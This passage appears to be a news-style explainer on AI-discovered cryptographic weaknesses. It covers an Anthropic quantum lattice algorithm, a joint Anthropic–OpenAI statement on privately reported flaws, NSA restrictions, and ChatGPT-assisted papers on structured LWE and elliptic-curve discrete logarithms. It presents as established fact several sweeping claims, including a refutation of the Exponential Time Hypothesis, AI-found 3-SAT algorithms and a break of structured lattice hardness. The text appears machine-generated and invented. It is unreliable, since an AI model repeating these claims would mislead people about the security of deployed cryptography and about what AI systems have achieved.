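Outsiders may not learn more soon. Soghoian cited a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already halted the laboratories' AI research on cryptography. The agency had proposed that any work that continued require security clearances and that it see the findings first. Soghoian thought a ban on such research would not work, and wanted independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to speak. He also asked whether the NSA had known about the weaknesses before the companies found them, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer.

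### Whether structured lattices are still hard for quantum computers

The joint statement seems to conflict with what Aaronson wrote on 30 November. He concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, the structured problems behind the main post-quantum schemes, "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, two of which depend on Module-LWE.

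Aaronson was discussing Anthropic's lattice algorithm, while the joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI was about the weaknesses they had reported privately. The companies wrote that those weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

| | Anthropic's lattice result | Weaknesses reported privately |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography concerned | Structured lattices, including the type used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Unnamed; probably older public-key systems |
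| Computer needed | A very large quantum computer | Not disclosed |
| Effect on NIST's post-quantum standards | Raises doubts about the long term, but far too slow at the sizes in use | None, according to both companies |
| Details published | Yes, on 30 November | No |

Aaronson also qualified his claim. He wrote the post before Anthropic released the paper, and said he was assuming the result was correct. After reading the details, he added an update, which Tsai reproduces. He wrote that the most important new information was that the running time grows exponentially with a power of the rank. The effect on encryption might therefore depend strongly on whether someone can reduce that growth.

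This narrowed his original claim without withdrawing it. If the rank stays fixed and the blocks grow without limit, the algorithm still runs in quasi-polynomial time, and complexity theorists do not call such a problem hard. His claim is consistent with NIST's confidence, which is about particular sizes at which the algorithm is useless.

The joint statement does not cover the lattice result, though, so it can't be used to dismiss that result. Aaronson expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices, which need larger keys. He recalled that when NIST chose its standards, he had asked why people did not accept larger keys in return for a problem less likely to have a clever solution. CIRG similarly asked for more diverse standards, even if they were somewhat less efficient.

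For now, the government is telling people to move to standards that Anthropic has less long-term confidence in than before. CIRG still favoured the move, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack needs. A hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve method protects a message as long as either part remains secure. If the unpublished weaknesses affect elliptic curves, the hybrid would rely more on its lattice half than its designers intended.

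### Links to the refutation

Anthropic's lattice algorithm is separate from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as CIRG noted, but other lattice research does build on the refutation. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), dated 21 November, is one example. ChatGPT wrote it with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. It assumes a theorem from the refutation and derives a subexponential running time for some structured LWE problems with secrets made of 0s and 1s and sufficiently small errors. It presents itself as an exposition for mathematicians to review and does not claim a practical attack. The underlying method starts to help only at sizes so large that no useful comparison with existing attacks was possible.

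The same document also attributes the theorem to a preprint on elliptic-curve discrete logarithms, so researchers have apparently applied these methods to the problem behind wallet signatures too. On 24 November, a paper giving a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms appeared in ePrint, an online archive of cryptography papers. It attracted enough attention that 菅野, an executive at the Japanese company GMO Connect, wrote a detailed reading titled *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that 'ECDSA has been broken'?").

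A subexponential running time would be a notable theoretical advance over Pollard's rho, the best general attack on elliptic curves, but would not by itself endanger a 256-bit key. If the method uses OpenAI's counting algorithm, that step is still brute force on any input small enough for a computer to store.

There is no public evidence that the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI reported privately are connected to the refutation. Neither company mentioned the refutation in the joint statement, and it would be strange for them to hurry their migration into the first half of 2027 because of a method that gains nothing on real keys. If the weaknesses do concern elliptic curves, they probably come from a different method or from an enormous improvement on the published one. The timing does not show whether there is a connection, because "recent months" could mean before or after the models found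 the 3-SAT algorithms on 16 October, and the companies have chosen not to give the dates.
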